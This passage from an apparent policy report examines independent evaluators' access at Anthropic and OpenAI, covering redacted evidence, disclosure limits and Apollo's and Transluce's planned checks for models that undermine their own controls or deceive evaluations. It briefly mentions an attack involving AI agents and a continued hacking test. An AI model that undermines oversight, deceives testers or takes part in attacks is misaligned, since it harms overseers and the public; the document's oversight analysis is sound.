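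Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and that they should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR's first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about incidents, but it shows that the public may not see much of an evaluator's evidence. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the cuts.

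OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo's part is the most relevant to quiet failures. Six Apollo staff will spend four months checking, among other things, whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).

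Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff will see raw reasoning traces and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused.

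Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, so the public might learn nothing if Transluce found a similar case. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than leaving them with the executives who run the tests, but the terms don't mention sending them to a public authority.

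In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

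Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. These limits matter most for recognition lag, because logs record what an agent did but seldom why staff judged it harmless. To learn why OpenAI let its hacking test continue after the 27 June alert, an assessor would need to question the people on call that day and read their messages to one another.
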